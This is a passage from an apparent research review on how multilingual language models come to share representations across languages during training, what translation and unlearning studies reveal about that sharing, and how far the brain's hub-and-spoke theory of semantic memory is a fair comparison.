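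*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that languages' representations merge during pretraining. For 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", Riemenschneider and Frank scored how well each neuron in BLOOM-560M distinguishes sentences that contain the concept from sentences that don't. Early in training, the best neurons for a concept differed between languages. Later, any two languages shared about a sixth of their top 500 neurons. Most of this change happened by step 100,000, and alignment barely changed from then to step 400,000.

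They also set the top 500 neurons for a Spanish concept to their typical values and let the model write without a prompt. At step 10,000, it wrote mainly in Spanish, for example about earthquakes. At step 400,000, activating the neurons it used for the Spanish concept produced English text about earthquakes. This is causal evidence that the neurons had become less tied to Spanish. It doesn't show that the concept had become English, because English may be the model's default output language.

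Riemenschneider and Frank report that information about the input language also became harder to extract. At step 1,000, a classifier could identify the language well at every layer. By step 400,000, its accuracy was only 57% at the first layer, and it dipped again in the middle layers. Riemenschneider and Frank used the state of one random token per sentence and only 80 training sentences per language, so the lower accuracy shows that the information became less accessible, not that it disappeared. The result therefore does not necessarily conflict with the near-perfect classifiers of Kim and Lee and of Martins and Dunn.

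Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed individual features through the training of BLOOM-1B. They used a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes several checkpoints with one common set of features. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to subject–verb agreement at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens, and divided each contribution by the total for all three:

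share at checkpoint *c* = |effect at *c*| / Σ |effect at *k*|

A feature for main verbs in English had a share of 0.78 at the first checkpoint and only 0.07 at the last. A feature for relative pronouns in several languages, such as "that" and "que", had a share of about a third at each checkpoint. So the model already used some grammar features across languages after 6 billion tokens, while some features specific to English later lost importance.

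For each language, Bayazit and colleagues also picked the ten features that mattered most for number agreement. The overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens and was much higher at 341 billion, although accuracy had already levelled off. Hindi and Arabic stayed more separate, and most of the features Hindi shared with other languages were for punctuation and brackets. With only ten features per language, small changes in ranking can shift the overlap a lot, so the dip may not mean much.

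### The first 20 billion tokens

Much of the disagreement about timing may come from how early in training the first checkpoint was saved. EuroLLM's first checkpoint comes after about 48 billion tokens. To see what happens before that, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and saved 200 checkpoints, one every 185 million tokens. They didn't deliberately include translations in the training data, whereas EuroLLM's data contained them throughout.

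The model first learned to copy. By 9.5 billion training tokens, it could repeat a word with 94% accuracy, but it also copied when it should have translated. Sometimes it copied just the start of a word. When asked for the French equivalent of the German "irrtümlich" ("mistaken"), it kept "irr" and wrote "irréparable". At around 11 billion training tokens, it began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations, which it couldn't do by copying.

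To test when the middle layers were ready, Körner and colleagues put the six middle layers of earlier checkpoints between the first ten and last eight layers of the final checkpoint. If the earlier middle layers already worked much as they would at the end of training, the final outer layers should be able to use them. The combined model reached 90% of the final translation accuracy with middle layers from the checkpoint at 18.8 billion training tokens, and 98% with those from 25 billion. The middle layers were therefore nearly ready well before the intact model could translate that accurately.

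However, the final model had seen only about 37 billion tokens and translated 32% of the words correctly, so these layers were mature only for a model early in its training. The evidence for a shared representation is also indirect, because the experiment shows when the middle layers become compatible with the final outer ones rather than examining hidden states directly.

This timing makes several of the findings compatible:

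| Model | Earliest checkpoint | Sharing across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Körner and colleagues' model | 0.2 billion tokens | copying first; translation without shared tokens from about 11 billion |
| BLOOM-560M | about 0.5 billion tokens | weak at first, much stronger by step 100,000 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1 billion tokens | increases during training |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | about 48 billion tokens | usable early, then gradually refined |
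| Apertus 8B | 210 billion tokens | already present, with little later change |

BLOOM-560M processed about half a million tokens per step, which means its neurons for Spanish concepts were still producing mainly Spanish at about 5 billion tokens. Most of its alignment was in place by about 50 billion, roughly where EuroLLM's checkpoints begin. A study that starts with EuroLLM or Apertus would miss most of this change. OLMo-2 probably took longer because its data was almost entirely English. *When Meanings Meet* also found that English copying states generally worked better than averaged ones in OLMo-2, especially early on.

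Some findings still conflict. Concept neurons in BLOOM-560M changed little after about 50 billion tokens, but the overlap in BLOOM-1B's grammar features rose substantially between 55 and 341 billion. Models may learn to share nouns before grammar. The encoder results suggest the opposite, since grammatical skills transferred earlier than XNLI, although XNLI requires much more than knowing what nouns mean.

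It is also unclear whether separate representations merge. In Körner and colleagues' model, the stage before shared translation was mostly copying, which doesn't require a separate concept space for each language. In BLOOM-1B, an English grammar feature may have declined because a new shared feature replaced it, rather than because it merged with its French counterpart.

Few models are available for settling this. Until Apertus was released, BLOOM was the only leading multilingual text generator with public checkpoints. Its developers released only four to eight for each model size, and Riemenschneider and Frank had to exclude two from each of the two sizes they studied because the files seemed corrupted.

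### The compression argument

Riemenschneider and Frank explain the merging as compression. At first a model can memorise what it needs for each language separately, but when its limited parameters run short, it has to store information more compactly. For example, storing information about 10,000 concepts in 20 languages takes 200,000 entries with separate copies, but 10,020 with one shared copy and an offset for each language. The model still has to store each language's words separately.

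The mutual information between languages rises during training, and this has been offered as evidence that a lack of room caused the change. Mutual information here measures how well a concept's neuron scores in one language predict its scores in another. But it rises whenever two languages become more alike, whatever the reason, and its curve closely follows the other measures of alignment, so it adds little support for that explanation.

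If limited capacity caused languages to share representations, smaller models should share more than larger ones trained on the same text. Dufter and Schütze's encoders fit this prediction, since a model far too large for its data barely aligned its two languages. But Zeng and colleagues found that alignment in BLOOM increased with size, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. They acknowledge that the reasons are speculative. Larger models also learn each language better, which could hide an effect of limited capacity.

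The timing is also hard to reconcile with the compression account. Körner and colleagues' model began translating words without shared tokens after only 11 billion tokens of training, while it was still improving quickly. It seems unlikely that the model had already run out of capacity.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) shows that models can develop similar representations of different languages without those languages competing for the same parameters. Models trained separately on single languages had hidden states that could be matched by a rotation. When the researchers rotated an English model's hidden state and inserted it into a German model, the German model usually switched to the English model's answer to a factual question. Each model may still have compressed what it learned from its own language. But competition between languages is needed, at most, to explain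 why their representations have the same orientation within a single model, and shared layers might be enough to explain that.

von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, provide a further test of whether sharing saves room. They trained 39 models with a billion parameters each on one or two languages and compared their losses after the same amount of text in the target language:

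transfer = (loss of monolingual model − loss of bilingual model) / loss of monolingual model

Adding a second language made the models worse at English on average, with a mean transfer score of −2.6%. This suggests that the languages competed for capacity or interfered with each other in some other way. Tokenizers that represented the second language better made the models' representations of translations much more similar in the early and middle layers, but barely changed the transfer scores. If greater similarity frees up capacity, that capacity didn't noticeably improve text prediction.

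A better test of the compression account would be to train models of several sizes on the same languages, save them often, and compare them when they predict text equally well. Von Rad and colleagues used a similar correction for model quality and found that about three quarters of the tokenizer's effect on alignment remained. If limited capacity drives sharing, smaller models should share more of their representations across languages at equal quality, and adding languages should increase sharing. Another possibility is that models share because reusing a representation is the fastest way to learn. Once a model has a useful representation of "house", linking "Haus" to it may reduce errors sooner than building a second one. If so, sharing should appear early even in models with spare capacity.

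## What translation quality and knowledge gaps show about sharing

If a model represents meaning in one space for all its languages, it should translate between any two of them about as well as its ability in each allows, and a fact it learned in one language should be available in the others. Translation scores mostly match the first prediction, but models often can't recall in one language a fact they learned in another.

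### Predicting translation from each language alone

Brinton and colleagues tested the prediction about translation on Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B, using every ordered pair of 18 languages. They scored translations with BLEU and fitted

BLEU(*S* → *T*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · ability(*S*) + *β*₂ · ability(*T*)

where *S* is the source language and *T* the target language. The share of the variance that this explains (R²) depends heavily on the measure of ability:

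| Measure of ability in a single language | Llama-3.1-8B | Aya-23-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per token | 0.046 | 0.002 |
| Preferring grammatical to ungrammatical sentences | 0.294 | 0.235 |
| Exam questions (GlobalMMLU) | 0.739 | 0.510 |

The researchers then added the product of the two abilities, which would raise R² if strength in both languages brought an extra benefit. It never raised R² by more than 0.004.

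They also dropped the ability measures and gave each language one number as a source, *a*, and one as a target, *b*:

BLEU(*S* → *T*) ≈ average + *a*(*S*) + *b*(*T*)

This explained 0.932 of the variance in Llama and 0.879 in Aya. To see what the formula rules out, suppose the average is 20, *a* is 3 for English, 1 for Spanish and −4 for Hindi, and *b* is 10, 2 and −12. The predicted scores are:

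| From | To English | To Spanish | To Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 25 | 11 |
| Spanish | 31 | – | 9 |
| Hindi | 26 | 18 | – |

The scores for English to Spanish, Spanish to Hindi and Hindi to English add up to 25 + 9 + 26 = 60. The scores for English to Hindi, Hindi to Spanish and Spanish to English add up to 11 + 18 + 31, which is also 60. The two sums are always equal under the formula, so any five scores determine the sixth. If the model had a special skill that added 6 points when translating Spanish into English, the sums would be 60 and 66, and no choice of *a* and *b* would fit exactly. But if the skill also added 6 points from English into Spanish, both sums would be 66 and the formula would still fit perfectly. Three languages are therefore too few to test the formula properly. The full data has 24 languages and 552 scores, with only 47 free numbers to fit them, so most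 special skills would show up as errors in the fit.

Those errors make up only 7% of the variance in Llama and 12% in Aya. But most of the variance is between target languages. The average score varies 9.3 times as much across target languages as across source languages in Llama, and 3.9 times as much in Aya. These figures imply that roughly two fifths of the variance among translations into the same language remains unexplained. Some of this is noise, but some could come from transfer between related languages. The large differences between target languages may also come partly from BLEU, which counts matching words and so may underrate translations into some languages more than others.

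Other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. A model that translated everything through English would lose some quality at each step, and the losses would add up. Even separate mechanisms for each language pair could look additive if each one improved with the amount of text in both languages. GlobalMMLU scores largely track the amount of text in a language, which may be why they predict translation quality so well.

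The attention heads are better evidence against separate mechanisms. For all 56 translation directions among eight languages, Brinton and colleagues estimated how much each head helps the model prefer a correct translation after reading the matching sentence instead of an unrelated one. Nine of the ten Llama heads with the largest translation-specific effect ranked in the top 30 for every direction.

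Removing the ten most helpful heads for a target language lowered BLEU about twice as much as removing random heads from the same layers. It also made the models less able to distinguish correct exam answers from incorrect ones. But it weakened their preference for grammatical sentences no more than removing random heads did, so the heads that help translation only partly overlap with those used in single-language tasks.

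### Learning Xhosa without translations

If a model translates through a shared space, learning to read a new language better should improve translation even without translated examples. Brinton and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and TinyAya-3B further on 100 million tokens. One version of each model saw mostly Xhosa, with some ordinary text in English, French and German, and the other saw Xhosa sentences paired with English translations. These are the BLEU scores:

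| Direction | Model | Before | Ordinary text | Paired text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa to English | Llama | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| Xhosa to English | TinyAya | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| English to Xhosa | Llama | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
| English to Xhosa | TinyAya | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |

When the models translated from Xhosa into English, ordinary text produced 99% of the gain from paired text in Llama and 73% in TinyAya. This is expected if Xhosa only needed a better connection to representations that already existed. Translation into Xhosa stayed very poor with either kind of text, and ordinary text produced only 38% of the gain from paired text in Llama. The result is also limited evidence about how the shared space arises, since both models had already finished pretraining.

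### Facts that stay in one language

Models can often recall a fact in one language but not in another. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), a model correctly answered in Arabic that Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia, but failed in English and Swahili, so models don't always recall facts best in English. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) also found regional facts that models could recall in only one language. Models may recall a fact better in the language most relevant to it, but differences in translation quality could also explain the pattern.

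With ordinary training data, it is hard to know whether a model learned a fact in one language and transferred it, or simply read it in both. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, solved this by inventing 2,048 facts, such as that "Cultramive" is a company selling silver-plated bicycles. They trained bilingual models from scratch and controlled how many documents about each fact appeared in each language, from none to 1,000. They then fitted

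accuracy in *A* = *α* + *β*₁ · (documents in *A*) + *β*₂ · (documents in *B*)

The ratio *β*₂/*β*₁ is how much a document in the other language helps, relative to one in the same language as the question. For example, if each English document raises accuracy on English questions by 0.05 points and each Arabic document raises it by 0.003, the ratio is 6%, so about 17 Arabic documents help as much as one English document.

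Averaged over both directions, the ratio was 0.9% for English and Arabic in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% in one with 7 billion. For English and Russian in the smaller model, it was 1.9%. The researchers also trained models on two copies of English with separate tokens, much like the Fake-English of the encoder studies. The ratio for the two copies was effectively zero at both sizes, even though they were otherwise identical.

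The encoders, by contrast, could transfer tasks from Fake-English to real languages. A model can apparently learn a general skill in a form that works across languages while storing particular facts separately. Gaber and colleagues added a training objective that made the states of matching passages more similar, but the English–Arabic ratio rose only to 2.5%. Replacing each Arabic word with an English one, while keeping Arabic word order and grammar, raised it to 12.6%. When they shuffled the dictionary, so that Arabic words were replaced with the wrong English ones, the ratio was only 3.0%, so the shared tokens had to have the right meanings.

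These are small training runs by current standards, and the larger English–Arabic model shared more. The experiment is still strong evidence that sharing representations, as the translation inequality defines it, doesn't guarantee shared knowledge. Two sentences can have similar states even if the later computation that retrieves a fact responds to only one of them.

### Entering the space, recalling the fact or wording the answer

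On the three-stage account, a model could fail to connect the question to the shared space, fail to recall the fact there, or fail to put the answer into the right language. Studies differ on which stage is the main point of failure.

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, examined questions that Llama-2-7B and BLOOM-560M answered correctly in English but not in another language, and located the failure in the last stage of processing. When they asked Llama-2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the logit lens showed "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the model answered 多伦多 ("Toronto"). On average, the correct answer rose in the ranking through the middle layers, and a wrong one overtook it near the end.

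They then replaced the last layers with a single linear map, *Wh* + *b*, fitted on correct answers. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama-2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. This supports their explanation, but the map removed only about a sixth of the errors.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found that most failures came earlier. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on 477 facts in six languages. In 21.7% of its errors, the lens showed the correct English answer around layer 21, but the model didn't output it in the target language. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer was never the lens's top prediction. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. Wang and colleagues kept only those that the model could answer in English, whereas the 78.3% can include questions that Llama can't answer in any language.

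Lu and colleagues could partly repair both kinds of error by adding vectors to the hidden states. One vector was the average difference between states in translation prompts and states in factual questions. Adding it raised the share of correct final answers from 40% to 68% in cases where the correct English answer had appeared. The other vector came from prompts with five solved examples and made the English answer appear more often. Adding both raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points. The model therefore had some knowledge and translation ability that it wasn't using. But we can't tell from the lens whether a missing English answer reflects poor recall or a failure to recognise what the question is about.

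Names seem to cause much of the trouble in mapping a question into the shared space. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, gave five models questions about local knowledge from around the world. After they adjusted for reading ability, accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher when the question was in the same script as the language the fact came from. Sharing a language or language family made no significant further difference.

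They then started the reasoning of three models with the key name in its original spelling, for example the Serbian name of a monastery in a question asked in English. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 when they matched. In Qwen3-235B, it reduced the gap between the two kinds of question from 6.6 points to 4.1. The original spelling may also help by clarifying an ambiguous name. But *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models answer more consistently across languages when they are better at translating the names involved.

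The gap persisted even though these models nearly always reasoned in English. It also extends beyond recalling stored facts. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) found that comprehension depended on the language of a passage even when the prompt contained all the necessary information, and answers that were full in one language were often only partial in another. *XLGoBench* (2026) found gaps between languages on reasoning puzzles, but only at intermediate difficulty.

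In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) taught models new facts in one language and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. It rose by 0.82 when the question and answer were both in that language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both were. Changing the question's language therefore removed much of the gain, and changing the answer's language as well removed most of the rest. However, they measured probability while feeding the model the correct answer word by word. When the answer was in the original language, the model could continue a memorised phrase without fully understanding the question, so 0.47 may overstate how well the questions connected to the fact.

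### Unlearning across languages

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. If all languages use the same stored fact, removing it in one should remove it in all. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, tested this by teaching Qwen2.5-7B about invented authors in one language and then unlearning some of them in the same language or another. The table gives the score for correct answers in the language of teaching, out of 100, and how much it changed:

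| Taught in | Score before | Unlearned in English | in Chinese | in German | in Russian | in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning in English substantially affected facts taught in German and Turkish, which also use the Latin script, but had little or no effect on facts taught in Russian and Chinese. The facts had also barely spread between languages. After being taught them in English, the model scored 93 in English but only 10 to 15 in the other languages.

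Unlearning that transfers poorly between languages is weaker evidence of separate storage than learning that transfers poorly, because a model can learn to withhold a fact in one language without losing it. Xiang and colleagues trained the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know". After this training, the similarity between languages stayed largely intact in the early and middle layers, while the later layers changed. The researchers conclude that unlearning mostly suppresses the answer.

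Skow and colleagues found a similar effect within a single language. In one example, they made a model unlearn a fact using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.54 to almost zero when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when the same question was in Devanagari.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, also found that most unlearning methods fail outside the language used for unlearning. Their own method instead removes directions in the model's weights that are tied to the facts. Removing the directions common to all languages made the model forget in every language, while removing those specific to one language affected mainly that language. This suggests that recall in Hindi, for example, depends on both shared directions and directions specific to Hindi.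 The result is more direct evidence of sharing than the other unlearning results, although the researchers were testing their own method.

### Whether the latent language affects performance

A model might still perform better if its middle layers stayed in one language. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* tested this by adding long passages in English, Japanese or Chinese to three models' prompts. It measured consistency by how much the logit lens's predictions changed between neighbouring layers when a different language became dominant. A lower score means greater consistency, so a negative correlation between the score and accuracy would support the idea.

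The correlations between consistency and accuracy had no common pattern. On English questions about geography and culture with added English text, the correlation was −0.97 in LLM-jp-3, −0.25 in Qwen2.5 and +0.98 in Gemma 3. In Gemma 3, accuracy fell from 29% to 12% as the passages grew longer, while the consistency score stayed at about 0.02, so accuracy can evidently fall sharply without any visible change in a model's latent language. But the study is weak evidence either way, because each correlation rests on only five passage lengths and longer passages could independently lower both consistency and accuracy.

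If a model's concepts lie close to English words, this might also cause cultural bias, by bringing assumptions common in English-speaking countries into its answers in other languages. Llama-2 leans towards American answers to Japanese questions about "our country", which is consistent with this. But a model trained mostly on English text would know more about the United States even if its concepts didn't lie close to English words.

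*Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) provides indirect evidence on this concern. It tried to remove stereotypes as well as facts, and the effects were largely limited to the language used for unlearning. If English-like concepts were the main source of stereotypes in every language, unlearning them in English should have affected other languages more, unless it only suppressed the English answers. A direct test would move a model's middle-layer states away from English words without changing what the model knows, then check whether its answers became less American.

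## How far the comparison with the brain holds

The semantic hub hypothesis is named after the hub-and-spoke theory of how the brain stores general knowledge, such as what an orange is and what to do with one. In this theory, separate spokes store how an orange looks, how it smells, what it is called and how to peel it. The spokes all connect to a hub in the anterior temporal lobes, the front parts of the lobes low on each side of the brain.

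The hub represents how similar things are overall. *Controlled Semantic Cognition* (Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga, 2026) gives the example of a pear, which is closer in shape to a light bulb than to an orange. The brain can group the pear with the orange only by combining shape with taste, smell and touch. However, a concept consists of the hub and spokes working together, according to *The neural and computational bases of semantic cognition* (Lambon Ralph, Jefferies and colleagues, 2017).

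### Evidence for a hub

The main evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys the anterior temporal lobes on both sides. Patients lose their knowledge of what things are. The loss affects their understanding of words, pictures, sounds, smells and touch, and their ability to name, draw and use objects. Yet their perception and their memory for everyday events can remain good, as Lambon Ralph (2014) notes in *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown*. Damage to a spoke has a narrower effect. People with word deafness can't understand spoken words, but they still understand written words and pictures.

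Magnetic stimulation, which briefly disrupts a small brain region in healthy people, distinguishes the hub from the spokes in a similar way. Stimulating the anterior temporal lobe slowed the naming of animals and man-made objects equally, while stimulating a parietal region involved in handling objects slowed only the naming of man-made objects, mainly those people handle. Brain scans long seemed to contradict the theory because standard functional MRI (fMRI) picks up little signal from the lower anterior temporal lobe. Scans that correct for this show activity there for words, pictures and sounds, but not for equally difficult tasks that don't involve meaning.

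Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004), in *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, built the theory into a neural network. The network received one kind of information about an object, such as an elephant's outline, and learned to produce the rest, such as its colour and name, through a shared set of hub units. Damaging those units reproduced the main features of semantic dementia, including the loss of specific knowledge first. Patients may no longer recognise a poodle, for example, but still know it is an animal.

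To see why a single hub would behave like this, suppose it represents "poodle" as (5, 1), "spaniel" as (5, −1) and "hammer" as (−5, 0). Damage that shifts "poodle" by two units can turn it into "spaniel", but not into "hammer". The network therefore needs no separate store for specific concepts. The network's success shows that damage to a hub could cause the symptoms, but it doesn't show that the brain has a hub.

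### Rival theories

In the nineteenth century, Carl Wernicke and Theodor Meynert proposed that a concept is the joint activity of directly connected sensory, motor and language regions. *Concepts, Control, and Context* explains that some modern theories of "embodied" meaning keep this idea, while others add a hub, a further layer that belongs to no particular sense. Without a hub, only widespread damage should impair every kind of knowledge at once. Semantic dementia is a problem for this view because it impairs every kind of knowledge even though the damage is concentrated in one area.

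Another theory proposes several "convergence zones", each linking the features of certain categories or serving certain tasks. The zones point to features stored elsewhere and don't represent how similar two concepts are. Lambon Ralph and colleagues object that this theory makes it hard to explain why patients with semantic dementia lose knowledge of nearly all categories.

But damage to the anterior temporal lobes doesn't always have such a general effect. Herpes simplex encephalitis, a brain infection, damages much of the same area, yet many patients have more trouble with living things than with man-made ones. The difference disappears when they have to distinguish breeds of dog or types of knife, so their difficulty may be with telling similar things apart. Recovery may also matter. When researchers damaged a hub-and-spoke network gradually, it lost all categories about equally, but when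 they damaged it suddenly and then retrained it, it recovered man-made objects better than animals. The infection's effects are therefore compatible with a single hub, but the location of the damage alone doesn't predict the symptoms.

Researchers also disagree about where the hub is and whether it exists. *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* notes that some place it in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, while others think that language itself provides the general categories. *Breakdown of category-specific word representations in a brain-constrained neurocomputational model* simulates semantic dementia without assigning meaning to any region in advance. Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga describe the hub's importance as well accepted, but *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations* (Anand, Patterson and colleagues,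 2024) still calls the question controversial. Much of the case for the hub comes from overlapping groups of researchers.

### Which network designs favour a single hub

A network can learn to connect several senses without developing a hub. *Reverse-Engineering the Cortical Architecture for Controlled Semantic Cognition* (Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph, 2021) compared seven network designs with equal numbers of units and connections. Each network learned 16 artificial objects, with 12 features in each of three "senses". Given an object's features in one sense, it had to produce either all of the object's features or only those the current task required.

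The researchers wanted to know whether a network represents objects by their overall similarity, as a hub should. For every pair of objects, they calculated the similarity of the full feature lists and the similarity of the network's internal states. The score is the correlation between the two:

score = corr(similarity of features, similarity of states)

A layer that groups pears with light bulbs gets a low score, and one that groups them with oranges gets a high score. Each network's score came from its best layer. The table shows how changes in design affected the score, using the midpoints of the reported confidence intervals:

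| Change in design | All features required | Only task-relevant features required |
|---|---|---|
| from direct links between senses to a hub for each pair | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| from a hub for each pair to one hub for all | +0.16 | +0.22 |
| moving the single hub one layer deeper | no clear change | +0.14 |
| adding a few shortcuts between the senses and the deep hub | +0.03 | +0.14 |
| adding hubs for each pair to the deep hub | −0.18 | −0.37 |

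A single deep hub worked best, and adding a hub for each pair of senses made the design worse. Jackson and colleagues explain that a network is less likely to use the common hub if it can connect two senses by a shorter route. But all seven designs eventually learned the tasks equally well, and the one without a hub learned fastest. A language model's ability to handle many data types is therefore not evidence that it has a hub.

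Language models have one of the features that favour a hub, since every data type passes through the same middle layers. But layers only add to the hidden state, so information can also reach the output without the middle layers changing it much. This resembles the shorter routes that weakened the hub in the simulations. The attention heads that Feucht and colleagues studied are consistent with this, because models can copy text token by token without the heads that carry concepts. The simulated networks were tiny, though, so we can't infer from them how strongly such a route would reduce the sharing of representations in a large model.

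### Matching the parts

If a language model's last layers count as spokes for output, the full comparison looks like this:

| Part | Hub-and-spoke theory | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Spokes | regions for each sense, movement and language | early and late layers |
| Hub | a region in each anterior temporal lobe | middle layers |
| Direction of processing | both ways between hub and spokes | from early to late layers |
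| Control by the task | separate regions, acting mainly outside the hub | the same hidden states carry task and concept |
| Dominant language | no special role | often has the closest words |
| Source of concepts | senses, action and language | text, sometimes with images or sound |

Spokes correspond only loosely to layers. Vision and hearing have their own brain regions, but English and Chinese pass through the same early layers of a language model, where only a small proportion of neurons is specific to either language. A separate vision encoder is more like a spoke, although in adapter-based models it is attached to a language model that has already learned its concepts from text. Languages also aren't separate senses, since a bilingual person hears both with the same ears. The best evidence for a hub in language models comes from translations, so it concerns a kind of sharing that the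 brain theory wasn't designed to explain.

#### Two-way connections

Signals in the brain travel from the hub back to the spokes. Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga discuss recordings from electrodes inside the right temporal pole, the front end of the temporal lobe, in people with epilepsy. The patients watched short videos and judged whether the actor was a man or a woman. About 140 milliseconds after the image appeared, signals began to travel forward from the lower outer part of the pole to its tip. Stronger signals began to travel back roughly 30 milliseconds later.

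The authors suggest that the return signals fill in the rest of a concept, so that seeing an orange can also activate knowledge of its taste. They also argue that the senses finally converge at the tip, whereas the strongest activity in fMRI studies lies about 1 to 3 centimetres further back. But the recordings involved only one visual task, so they don't show that the tip combines several senses. In their scheme, the tip stores only a label that links a concept's features, so it resembles a convergence zone more than earlier versions of the hub did.

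A language model has no equivalent of these return signals within a single pass. The state at layer 20 can't change the state at layer 5, either for the same token or for later ones. Later layers can affect earlier ones only through the output, when the model generates a word and takes it as new input. The model also uses different layers to produce words than to first process them, whereas in the brain theory the hub reactivates the same spokes that supplied the information.

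#### Control by the task

The brain's hub has to represent a piano in much the same way whether someone wants to play it or move it. In the theory, separate control regions select the knowledge relevant to each task. Simulations by Jackson and colleagues support this separation. The score was about 0.3 lower when the task signal acted directly on the hub than when it acted on the outer layers.

In a language model, the middle-layer state at the end of a prompt can contain the concept, the task and the output language together. Dumas and colleagues found that at this position, Llama-2 sets the output language in an earlier layer than the concept. The state at the position of a word such as "Buch" is a better counterpart to the brain's hub, because Dumas and colleagues could use it for both translations and definitions.

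#### Anchoring and the contents of the hub

The hub-and-spoke theory has no equivalent of anchoring in a dominant language. Its hub is supposed to belong to no single sense. Lambon Ralph and colleagues argue that the hub's edges vary, with parts that are more strongly connected to visual regions responding more to pictures, and parts that are more strongly connected to language regions responding more to speech. But these differences are gradual and depend on location, and they don't make the hub as a whole favour one kind of input. The comparison therefore makes the sharing and causal-use claims somewhat more plausible, but doesn't support the anchoring claim.

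The brain's hub also seems to cover less than the one proposed for language models. Patients with semantic dementia can usually still understand simple quantities, an ability that probably depends on parietal regions. Lambon Ralph and colleagues suggest that the brain may learn about number, space and grammar through a different pathway from the one it uses for objects and words. Wu and colleagues include arithmetic in the models' shared hub. If the comparison with the brain were a reliable guide, arithmetic would be the most likely exception. The evidence that English number words appear in models' calculations is weak, although this may have nothing to do with the brain.

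People also learn many concepts by seeing, touching and using things, which a text-only model can't do. This limits what the model's spokes could contain, so its concept of an orange might not include taste, but it doesn't rule out a hub. In the brain theory, the hub forms by learning which features go together across different experiences, including verbal descriptions. A model trained on several languages could learn in a similar way from how words occur together.

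### Two languages in one brain

Bilingual people are a more direct comparison for multilingual models. *Semantic Processing in Bilingual Aphasia* describes experiments in which seeing a word makes a related word easier to process, even when the two are in different languages. In highly proficient bilinguals, the effect is about equally strong whichever language comes first. This is good evidence that the two languages rely on some shared knowledge of meaning, but it doesn't show where or how the brain represents that knowledge.

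Brain scans of bilingual people often show overlapping activity for their two languages. *Intraoperative Brain Mapping in Multilingual Patients* cites a 1999 study of eight fluent English–Spanish bilinguals who judged the meanings of words. Both languages activated the same areas, and a direct comparison found no difference. But the review also notes that results vary widely, probably because the methods do. Overlap is also weak evidence of shared representations, because fMRI can't distinguish neighbouring groups of neurons that each respond to only one language.

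A stricter test is to train a classifier on brain activity in one language and apply it to activity in the other, much as Hua and colleagues transferred probes between artificial languages. *Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations* describes two studies that did this with words. When participants listened to words and judged whether they referred to living things, the classifier transferred between languages in several regions, including the left anterior temporal lobe. When participants read silently, it transferred in other regions, such as the left inferior frontal gyrus, but not in the anterior temporal lobe. The listening study fits the idea that the proposed hub serves both languages, and the reading study is only weak evidence against it because fMRI can easily miss activity in the anterior temporal lobe.

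Hu, Yang and colleagues (2019) extended the method to whole sentences in *Common Neural System for Sentence and Picture Comprehension Across Languages*. They showed pairs of items to 32 Chinese–Japanese bilinguals and asked whether both items belonged to the same event. Each item was a picture or a sentence in either language. They trained classifiers to detect from brain activity whether the items matched, and they interpret the results as evidence of a common system for comprehension. But the classifiers could succeed by detecting surprise or a yes-or-no decision, without recognising what the sentences were about. The similarity tests on language models at least compare particular sentences with their translations.

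Other evidence points to some separation between languages. *Intersecting distributed networks support convergent linguistic functioning across different languages in bilinguals* found both separate and overlapping patterns of brain activity for reading Chinese and English. *Selective deficit of second language* describes an Arabic–Hebrew bilingual whose brain damage selectively impaired Hebrew, the second language. This doesn't require each language to have its own store of meaning, because the damage could have affected Hebrew words or grammar and left the underlying concepts intact. Similarly, disabling language-specific neurons in a model can harm one language much more than others, even if the languages share concepts.

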